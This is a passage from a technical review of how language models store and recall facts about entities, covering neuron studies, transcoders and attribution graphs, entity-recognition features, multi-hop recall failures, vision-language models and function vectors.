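$$\mathbb{E}[n \mid A, B] - \mathbb{E}[n \mid A, \bar{B}] - \mathbb{E}[n \mid \bar{A}, B] + \mathbb{E}[n \mid \bar{A}, \bar{B}]$$

The result is 0 for a plain sum of the two names' effects, 1 for an AND, and −1 for an OR. Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's activation function shows whether the neuron computes the combination itself or receives it from earlier neurons. Among neurons whose output directly reaches head 20 of layer 16, their own activation functions accounted for only about 23 percent of the total effect in the median case, and most of the effect came from earlier layers. The team consider this strong evidence against single-step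 detokenization, but they warn that the experiment is complex and involved many subjective choices.

### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, allows for intermediate steps. Early MLP layers turn the sum of the name vectors into a scrambled vector (a hash) that has almost nothing in common with any other name's vector, even if the two names share a surname. Later layers map this vector to facts. After scrambling, a single neuron could respond to all baseball players without also responding to people who have one player's first name and another's surname.

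In its pure form, the hypothesis predicts that the sport is unreadable in the scrambling layers and appears suddenly afterwards. The team trained linear probes on 80 percent of the two-token names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was already about 50 percent for the summed name vectors, probably because some names are distinctive. It then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with the largest step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would also work the same way on famous and invented names, but MLP outputs were larger for names the model had learned.

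One prediction held up, which was that MLP layers do more than add up contributions from the two names. If a layer only added them up, its outputs would obey the equation for $S$ above, with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan on one side and Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan on the other. The team measured how far the outputs departed from this equation, on a scale from 0 (the equation holds) to 1 (the swapped names are no closer to the originals than random unknown names are). Most MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers depart further from simple addition. In the residual stream, which also keeps the earlier vectors, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

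The pure version of hash and lookup is therefore false. A mixed version, in which the layers scramble names and add facts at the same time, fits all the results, but it rules out so little that the team found it extremely hard to test.

### The team's verdict

The team wanted to explain how the weights of the five layers produce the sport, and they say they mostly failed. After six to seven months of full-time work, they recommended treating the early layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for the whole name much like the input vector for a single token. Researchers would then study what this vector contains and how later layers use it.

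They also argued that the failure was unsurprising, because no rule connects "Tim Duncan" to basketball. A model has to memorize the pair, and it can do so without intermediate concepts that a person would recognize. They had similar trouble interpreting small networks trained to memorize random labels for pairs of numbers, even though they had all the data for those networks. However, they had only 1,500 facts with which to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons, so a larger set of facts might reveal structure that they missed.

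One member of the team later called the project's results fairly negative and concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. The team member still rated the circuit analysis highly but had seen little work build on it.

### Neurons for sports and occupations

The athlete study did find one readable neuron. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds more strongly to a randomly chosen baseball player than to a randomly chosen athlete from another sport in about 89 percent of cases. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers, but it still distinguished the players fairly well (83 percent) when the team removed that signal from its input. It isn't purely a baseball neuron, since it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links".

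Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons systematically with sparse probes, linear probes that may use only a few neurons. They tested more than 100 features, including people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Single neurons for facts about people tended to appear only in sufficiently large models. Some individual neurons indicated a person's gender or whether the person was alive, and others responded to the names of particular kinds of athletes.

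The athlete neurons were less specific than they first appeared. The team averaged their activations over the whole vocabulary and found that the neurons responded to words about a sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Occupations pose the same problem. A probe distinguishing politicians from other people may find a neuron for politics, and one distinguishing politicians from random words may find a neuron for people. By analogy, a neuron that responds to "Marie Curie" and looks like a physicist neuron might respond to any word about physics. It could still help the model answer "physicist", but it would mark a result of the lookup without showing how earlier layers connected her name to physics.

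### Features and transcoders

If neurons are ambiguous because of superposition, a different set of units might be easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Ideally, each direction is a feature that stands for one recognizable property. A transcoder instead imitates an MLP layer, predicting the layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time.

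Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. At layer $\ell$, the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ are

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

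where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses these features to show how a model arrived at one particular answer. The researchers first replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. Because its predictions are imperfect, they add an error term at each layer and position that makes up the difference for this prompt. They then keep the attention weights and normalization factors fixed at the values from the original run. With these held constant, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

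$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from one to the other, including routes through attention heads.

Suppose a feature at the end of the Curie prompt promotes "physicist". It receives 3 from a feature for Marie Curie, 1.5 from a feature for professions and 0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 5, and the tenth that comes from the error term is unexplained. The full graph can have millions of these connections, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the answer. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and error terms and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, group similar ones by hand, and then test the graph by changing feature activations in the original model.

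Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to the same Michael Jordan prompt in an 18-layer model, which answered "basketball" with 65 percent confidence. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another led from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features about basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path. This is close to the additive account, in which the relation and the name contribute separately.

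The graph is harder to interpret at the name itself. The group of features at "Jordan" includes some that respond to "Michael", one in layer 1 that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", some for other celebrities, and some with no single meaning, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues describe the mechanisms at this position as complex and refer to the athlete study.

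### How much an attribution graph leaves out

The error terms guarantee that a graph reproduces the model's output, so a matching output is not evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. In one representative graph, features and words accounted for 80 percent of the important inputs, but only 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt's words.

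Attribution graphs also do not explain why an attention head attended to the name, only what it carried from there to the final position. If the relation selects the attribute through these attention weights, as in the staged account, the graph includes the result of that selection without explaining it.

The transcoder can also combine steps that the original model performs in several layers, a risk that matters especially for the lookup. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version placed them all in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph may misrepresent the model's mechanism. The layer 1 feature for "Michael Jordan" could likewise summarize work that several MLP layers do together. When the team changed features in the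 graph and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8) but diverged as they passed through more layers.

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

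### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need learned features. They point out that earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which mix many neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored every neuron's contribution in one backward pass through a linearized version of the model.

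Their main test was grammatical. For instance, the model had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The team set all but the highest-scoring neurons to their average activations. Exempting about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and averaging only those 200 removed almost all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neuron circuits also need no error terms, because neurons are part of the model.

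The team then repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas (discussed in the next section). In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which matched those in the original study. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made it answer with the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

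The match is impressive given that the model and the kind of unit are different, but people chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, and the team picked the scaling factor for each group. The descriptions also fit loosely, since one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. These neurons may help the model get from Dallas to Texas, but their labels don't explain how the model distinguishes Texan cities. "Dallas" is also a single word, so the model does not have to combine a first name with a surname.

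The contrast with the athlete study could be partly due to differences between the models. Llama's MLP layers have a gate, an extra multiplication that Pythia's lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates may let a layer hold more features while keeping few neurons active.

### Whether readable features explain the lookup

If a graph connects a Marie Curie feature to a physics feature, and both are real parts of the computation, the weight between them is the stored association, as in the associative-memory view. The connection doesn't explain how the model gets from the tokens of her name to the Curie feature. A transcoder feature can do this in one step, because it has its own threshold and can compute an AND. The neurons in Pythia-2.8b instead combined the tokens over several layers, and no one could interpret the intermediate results.

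Better features would not necessarily close this gap. The athlete study suggests that a very large sparse autoencoder might find a feature for Michael Jordan, but a feature spread over many neurons can depend on all their activation functions, so explaining how the layer produces it would still require understanding the whole layer. The single-entity neurons that *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found in Qwen2.5-7B are easier to use as evidence because they are part of the model itself. They show that the model has a recognizable unit for some people, but not how earlier layers combine the name's tokens to activate it.

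For now, interpretable features mostly represent the lookup's inputs and outputs. They are enough to test the later stages of recall, where the model combines a person's attributes with the relation. If the athlete study's view of memorization is correct, there may be little more to interpret between them, since a table of unrelated facts has no general method behind it.

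## What failures of recall show: unfamiliar names, chained questions and pictures

Most of the studies so far discarded the prompts that the model got wrong. Wrong answers can also test the four accounts, because each account places the retrieval of a fact somewhere in the network, and some questions should prevent the model from retrieving it there. If early layers at the name supply a person's attributes, they should have none to supply for a name the model never learned. A question about the birthplace of someone's mother should be hard if the model identifies the mother only after those layers have run. Giving the model a photograph of Marie Curie instead of her name could cause the same problem.

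### Features that mark a name as known

In the additive account, the words "plays the sport of" raise the scores of sports regardless of whom the prompt names, so the model should name a sport even for an unknown person. Lindsey and colleagues observed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. When they had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", although it didn't recognize the name. In its usual role as an assistant, it apologized and said it could find no record of such an athlete. Some signal in the network must therefore distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

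Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for this signal in Gemma 2, an open model, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors at the name position into features, and scored each feature $j$ by

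$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. They computed the score separately for the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.8 for players but 0.1 for films therefore loses to one that scores 0.5 for everything. For features that mark unknown entities, they reversed the sign.

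The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in the smaller model levelled off from about layer 9. One known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features also responded more often than the known-entity ones to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

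To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando's team put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every question. Adding the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often than usual, and in one case the model invented an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

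The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is a large disturbance. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by changing the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline, so fine-tuning seems to have used a signal that already existed.

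### How recognition affects what heads read from the name

In the smaller Gemma model, the team also found heads that move attributes from the name to the final position, as in the staged account. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced their attention to that name, and adding the known-entity direction increased their attention.

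The attention weight scales everything a head reads from the name. If a model stopped recognizing "Marie Curie" and attended less to her name, such a head would contribute less to both "physicist" and "Warsaw", even if her vector still contained both. The relation words would then have more influence on the answer, as they seem to have had for Michael Batkin. The steering experiment doesn't show that weaker attention also makes the model decline to answer, because the added direction could affect refusal in another way.

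Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, had earlier shown that attention to the name predicts whether an answer is right. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts in total. Their predictor is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot A + b)$$

where $A$ lists the attention weight that every head in every layer places on the name from the final position, $w$ and $b$ are fitted, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For names of several tokens, they used the highest weight on any of them, because the last token isn't always the important one. For "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for instance, most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

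The 7-billion-parameter model gave the right birth year for only 18 percent of basketball players. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the attention-based predictor scores the correct one higher 81 percent of the time. The model's own probability for its answer did about as well (82 percent), and the player's popularity, measured by the number of links on his Wikidata page, did worse (74 percent). Among the fifth of answers with the lowest attention-based scores, 95 percent were wrong, but so were 47 percent of those in the highest fifth. Strong attention to a name therefore does not guarantee that the model knows the requested fact.

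For most of the single-fact datasets, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted the two smaller models' errors about as well as weights from all the layers. This suggests that many errors are already likely before the last layers run. However, the attention weights also predict how popular a player is, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed, so low attention could be a sign of an obscure name rather than the cause of the error.

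### A famous and an unfamiliar Michael

Lindsey and colleagues traced the recognition signal further with the attribution graphs described in the previous section. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologized instead of naming one. In the graph for this response, features about sport increase the model's tendency to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

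When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of features that mark known entities and known answers. This group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The path that determines whether the model answers is thus partly separate from the path that produces the answer.

Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared to the features' normal activations, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

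In one error that arose without intervention, the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a well-known paper on image classification that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, the features were inactive and the model declined without intervention. The features therefore seem to respond to a familiar person even when the model lacks the particular fact. A model that recognizes Marie Curie could misattribute a paper to her for the same reason.

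None of the four accounts includes a recognition signal, though all of them could. Such a signal makes causal tracing harder to interpret, because the added noise may make a name unfamiliar as well as hide the facts attached to it, and restoring a vector may bring back recognition along with the attribute.

### Why a second lookup may come too late

Suppose the prompt is "The mother of Irène Joliot-Curie was born in". The model has to get from Irène to Marie Curie, and from Marie Curie to Warsaw. Researchers call Marie Curie the bridge entity. Her name isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute a representation of her from Irène's name.

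If this representation is ready only after layer 10, but the weights that link Marie Curie to Warsaw are in layers 3 to 8, the model can't use them, because it runs through its layers once per token and information can't return to an earlier layer. The model can then fail to answer the question even if its weights store both facts. Storing the second fact again in later layers would solve this, as would storing "birthplace of the mother" as a separate relation, although the theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues shows how inefficient separate relations become for many chains.

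Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model can sometimes answer such questions without the bridge. For the profession of Irène's mother, it could say "physicist" because Irène was one too. The team therefore removed questions that the model still got right without the first entity or without the first relation. From the rest, they drew two groups for each model, one of questions it answered correctly and one of questions it got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own.

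They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which the vector at the end of the first entity's name made the model describe the bridge. They also tried to repair wrong answers by back-patching, which inserts a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue from there.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first found, right answers | Bridge first found, wrong answers | Repaired at the name | Repaired at the final position |
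|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

On average, the answer appeared at the final position several layers after the bridge appeared at the name. In Llama 3 8B, for example, this was layer 13.5 for questions it got right. This order fits a two-step process, but the evidence that lateness causes the errors is more mixed. The bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four of the models, though only slightly later in Llama 2 7B, and earlier in the other two. These averages also cover only the questions for which Patchscopes found the bridge, between 41 and 78 percent of them depending on the model and group. The layers after the insertion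 may have helped to identify the bridge, so it could form later than the figures suggest.

Back-patching shows that many failed questions become answerable if the model can process its own vector again. But Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a question as repaired if any pair worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. The repairs also don't all concern the second step. When applied at the name, back-patching in Llama 2 13B worked best with vectors from low layers, which gives the model another attempt at the first step, finding the bridge.

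The questions that the models answered correctly also give evidence about where facts are stored. In all six models, MLP outputs at the final position ranked the predicted word first more often than attention outputs did (68.5 versus 28.8 percent in Llama 2 13B). Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for one-step facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The second step therefore looks more like argument passing, though, as in Yan and Jia's study, it is unclear whether the MLP layers retrieve the answer or only amplify it.

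### Replacing the intermediate step

If a model uses the bridge, replacing it should change the answer predictably. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote capitals in general. Both groups of features then make "Austin" more likely, much as the name and the relation both contribute in the additive account.

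When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but those for capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. The team then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacement features for places other than US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

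This is better evidence for an intermediate step than finding the bridge with Patchscopes, because it shows that the answer depends on that step. But it concerns only one prompt, and the same graph contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The two cities may have appeared together in the model's training data so often that its answer depends only partly on Texas.

### When the intermediate person wins

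The questions in *Hopping Too Late* put both relations before the name, so the vector at the name can already depend on them. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, put the name first, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". At "mother", the model hasn't reached "spouse" yet, so it prepares the answer "Maria", just as it would if the question were only who Mozart's mother was.

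Llama 2 7B was tested on 568 chains of three people, such as Mozart, his mother Maria and her husband Leopold. The correct person (Leopold) ranked above two likely errors in 52.3 percent of cases. The intermediate person (Maria) ranked first in 42.4 percent, and the first person's own relative (Mozart's wife Constanze) in 5.3 percent. About 89 percent of the errors therefore stopped halfway along the chain.

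To find out why, Yu and colleagues measured how much individual neurons and parts of attention heads raised the log-probability of the model's answer, and added up these contributions by layer and position. When the model wrongly stopped at the intermediate person, information from the upper layers at "mother" contributed much more to its answer than when it answered correctly. Attention heads read this information at about layer 28, which leaves only the last few of the 32 layers to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers do raise the probability of "Leopold", but the same information raises the probability of "Maria" more. They saw a similar trend in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

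They think this partly supports Biran and colleagues' explanation. The second step does start late, but it can still happen at that depth. The model gives the intermediate answer instead because support for that answer began building earlier. The additive account describes this error well, since a word can have the highest total score even though it answers only part of the question.

Yu and colleagues' analysis of one-step questions also suggests that retrieval continues after the name. In prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", the lead of "Maria" over "Leopold" began to grow only at "mother" and at the final position, after the model had extracted attributes at the name. They attribute this lead to attention and MLP neurons in deeper layers, which combine Mozart's features with the relation to produce a particular person. In their version of the staged account, late layers therefore also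 contribute knowledge.

The team then ran the model twice, adding a component that lets layer 6 in the second pass read vectors that higher layers computed in the first. With this component trained, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly, up from 8.8 percent. For the Mozart question, the component learned to read from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the analysis had located the intermediate answer. The result fits the idea that early layers hold facts the model can't retrieve when it finds the intermediate answer only in later layers, although some of the gain may come from the training itself.

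### Recognizing an entity from a picture

A question about a picture also has two steps, even if it asks for only one fact. Many vision-language models combine an existing language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. An adapter passes these vectors to the language model in place of words. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, the model first has to identify the glacier and then retrieve "Argentina".

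Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 such models on questions about pictures and the same questions in text. If a model was built on an existing language model, that language model answered the text version. They discarded pictures whose entity the model failed to identify, so the remaining errors are not simply failures of recognition. Each model answered 1,000 questions, and 11 of the 14 did worse with pictures than with text.

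| Model | Correct with the name in text | Correct with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |

The three LLaVA models use an adapter and had relatively little training on images. Qwen2.5-VL also uses an adapter but had far more image training, and Gemma 3 was trained on text and images together from the start. To see which layers each model relies on, the team added noise to the name or the picture and used gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer's clean output would recover the answer. With names in text, all the language models relied on early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the prompt, the two sites Meng and colleagues had described. With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B still used both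 sites, but the LLaVA models used only the later one.

Linear probes suggest why. The team trained them to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, using the vectors at the question's words. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the probes worked well at every layer. In the LLaVA models, they did poorly until the middle or later layers, by which time the early MLP layers had already run without a usable representation of the entity.

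If the LLaVA models miss those layers, supplying the layers' output should help. For each model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it got wrong but its language model got right. They recorded the early MLP outputs at the name in the text version and inserted them into the run with the picture. Since a picture has no name position, they used gradients to choose where to insert them. This recovered 35 percent of the lost answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16 percent, and back-patching the picture's own vectors recovered 13 percent.

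Inserting the early MLP outputs from the text run helped more than back-patching, which gives the model a second pass through early layers. This favours the lookup account. The outputs may contain the fact itself, or only a clear representation of the entity that later layers can use. Almost two thirds of the answers remained wrong, perhaps partly because LLaVA's training had also changed the language model's weights, so the inserted vectors no longer fitted them exactly.

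A model can also get around the problem by reasoning in words before it answers, since it can write down the entity's name and then process it as text. This raised Pixtral-12B from 36 to 48 percent, slightly above the 45 percent its language model reached with the same instruction. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28 to 37 percent, but LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by one point.

The LLaVA models still answered between 19 and 28 percent of the picture questions correctly without reasoning in words. The estimates of which layers matter came from these correct answers and showed no contribution from early layers at the image positions. The method could have missed a weak contribution spread over many of those positions. If it did not, the models retrieved the facts through later layers alone, which would give a practical role to deeper routes like those that Hochman and colleagues have so far shown only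 by intervening in the model.

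## Analogies between pairs of entities in pretrained models

The prompt "Marie Curie is to physicist as Pablo Picasso is to" is a proportional analogy in which the relation, profession, is left unstated. To solve it by analogy, a model has to infer the relation between Curie and "physicist", apply it to Picasso and retrieve "painter". A model that can retrieve both professions may still fail because it infers the wrong relation or doesn't apply the right one. It may also answer correctly without using the analogy, if "painter" is the word it associates most strongly with Picasso.

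Word order helps the model. "Physicist" comes after "Marie Curie", so the vector at "physicist" can reflect the relation between the two, and the vector at Picasso's name can depend on the whole first pair.

### Adding the difference between two words

The idea that a relation can be a direction is older than transformers. Word2Vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every word one fixed vector. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts its best-known result: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". For any analogy "A is to B as C is to D", the rule is

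$$D \approx B - A + C$$

Suppose the first entry of a vector separates people from occupations and the second separates science from art. Curie is $(1, 3)$, "physicist" is $(4, 3)$, Picasso is $(1, 0)$ and "painter" is $(4, 0)$. Subtracting Curie's vector from the vector for "physicist" gives $(3, 0)$, and adding this to Picasso's vector gives $(4, 0)$, which is "painter".

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) treats an analogy as a function that turns one word vector into another, and calls it linear if the function only adds a fixed displacement vector. Such a function is a linear relational embedding whose matrix is the identity and whose offset is the displacement vector.

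A fixed displacement $r$ can't be exact for professions. If adding $r$ to Curie's vector and to Einstein's vector both gave the vector for "physicist", Curie and Einstein would have the same vector. The rule picks the word nearest to the sum, so it can still work if physicists' vectors are close together. With Einstein at $(2, 3)$, the sum is $(5, 3)$, and "physicist" is still the nearest occupation. But people's vectors also differ in nationality, period and much else, and those differences can move the sum towards the wrong word.

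The vectors inside a language model contain even more information irrelevant to an analogy. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which begins with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is a singular noun. It proposes that Word2Vec-style arithmetic works in language models only within the part of the vector that represents meaning. For surface properties such as a word's first letter, the same arithmetic works much better on the output of certain copying heads than on the raw vectors.

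### A similar addition in MLP layers

Some language models seem to perform such an addition themselves. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens at the final position showed "Poland" as the top word from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The change came from the MLP output of layer 19.

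They saved that output vector and tested it in a prompt unrelated to capitals. The prompt repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China", so that the model would be about to write "China" again. When the saved vector replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across 248 countries and territories, the average rank of the capital improved from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3 percent of cases. In about 37 percent of cases, the vector had no real effect. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J.

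The vector came from a prompt about Poland but could produce "Beijing", so it doesn't contain the answer. It shifts the prediction from countries towards capitals, and the model's existing information about China must determine which capital it predicts. This is the argument passing that Lv and colleagues later described.

These results are limited evidence about the Curie analogy. The prompts contained the word "capital", so the model didn't have to infer the relation. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense. They didn't find it in the tasks they tried where several inputs can share an output, as when several people share a profession.

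### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied how a model infers a relation from examples alone. Their prompts listed ten pairs, such as ten countries with their capitals, followed by a new input. They averaged each attention head's output at the final position over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the pairs no longer matched, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they replaced one head's output $a_h$ with its average $\bar{a}_h$ from the intact prompts:

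$$\text{effect}(h) = P_{\text{shuffled}}(y \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P_{\text{shuffled}}(y)$$

In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For a task $t$, the function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

To test the function vector $v_t$, Todd and colleagues added it at the final position of a prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The prompt contained only a new input, with no examples. On six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, this raised average accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 70B. The test covered only inputs that the model got right when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips and windmills, but with the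 function vector for capitals it continued with Amsterdam.

The function vector study covers more than 40 tasks, including matching people to their occupations, which uses data from Hernandez and colleagues. The study's reported averages combine factual relations with tasks such as choosing the first word of a list, so they don't show how well a function vector works for occupations. On the closely related task of matching athletes to their sports, adding the function vector had little effect in GPT-J.

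A function vector does more than the displacement in Word2Vec. Antonyms show this most clearly. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big":

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

No fixed displacement can produce antonyms in both directions, yet a single function vector makes the model produce them, so the rest of the network must respond to the vector differently depending on the word. Adding the vector had the strongest effect in early or middle layers and almost none in the last layers. This also supports the conclusion, because if the vector only raised the scores of suitable words, adding it in the last layers would work just as well.

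Function vectors raise the scores of suitable words to some extent. The one for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", much like the relation heads in the additive account. But when Todd and colleagues built another vector whose scores for the entire vocabulary almost matched the original's, accuracy on capitals was 29 percent instead of 83. Accuracy on antonyms fell less, from 48 to 40 percent.

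The Word2Vec rule also works on function vectors for some tasks. Adding the vectors for "give the last item of the list" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the vector for "give the first item", produces a vector for "give the capital of the last item". GPT-J did this task correctly 60 percent of the time with the computed vector, compared to 32 percent with ten examples and no vector. For translating the last item into French, a vector computed the same way reached only 6 percent, compared to 45 percent with examples.

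### Whether the vector represents the relation itself

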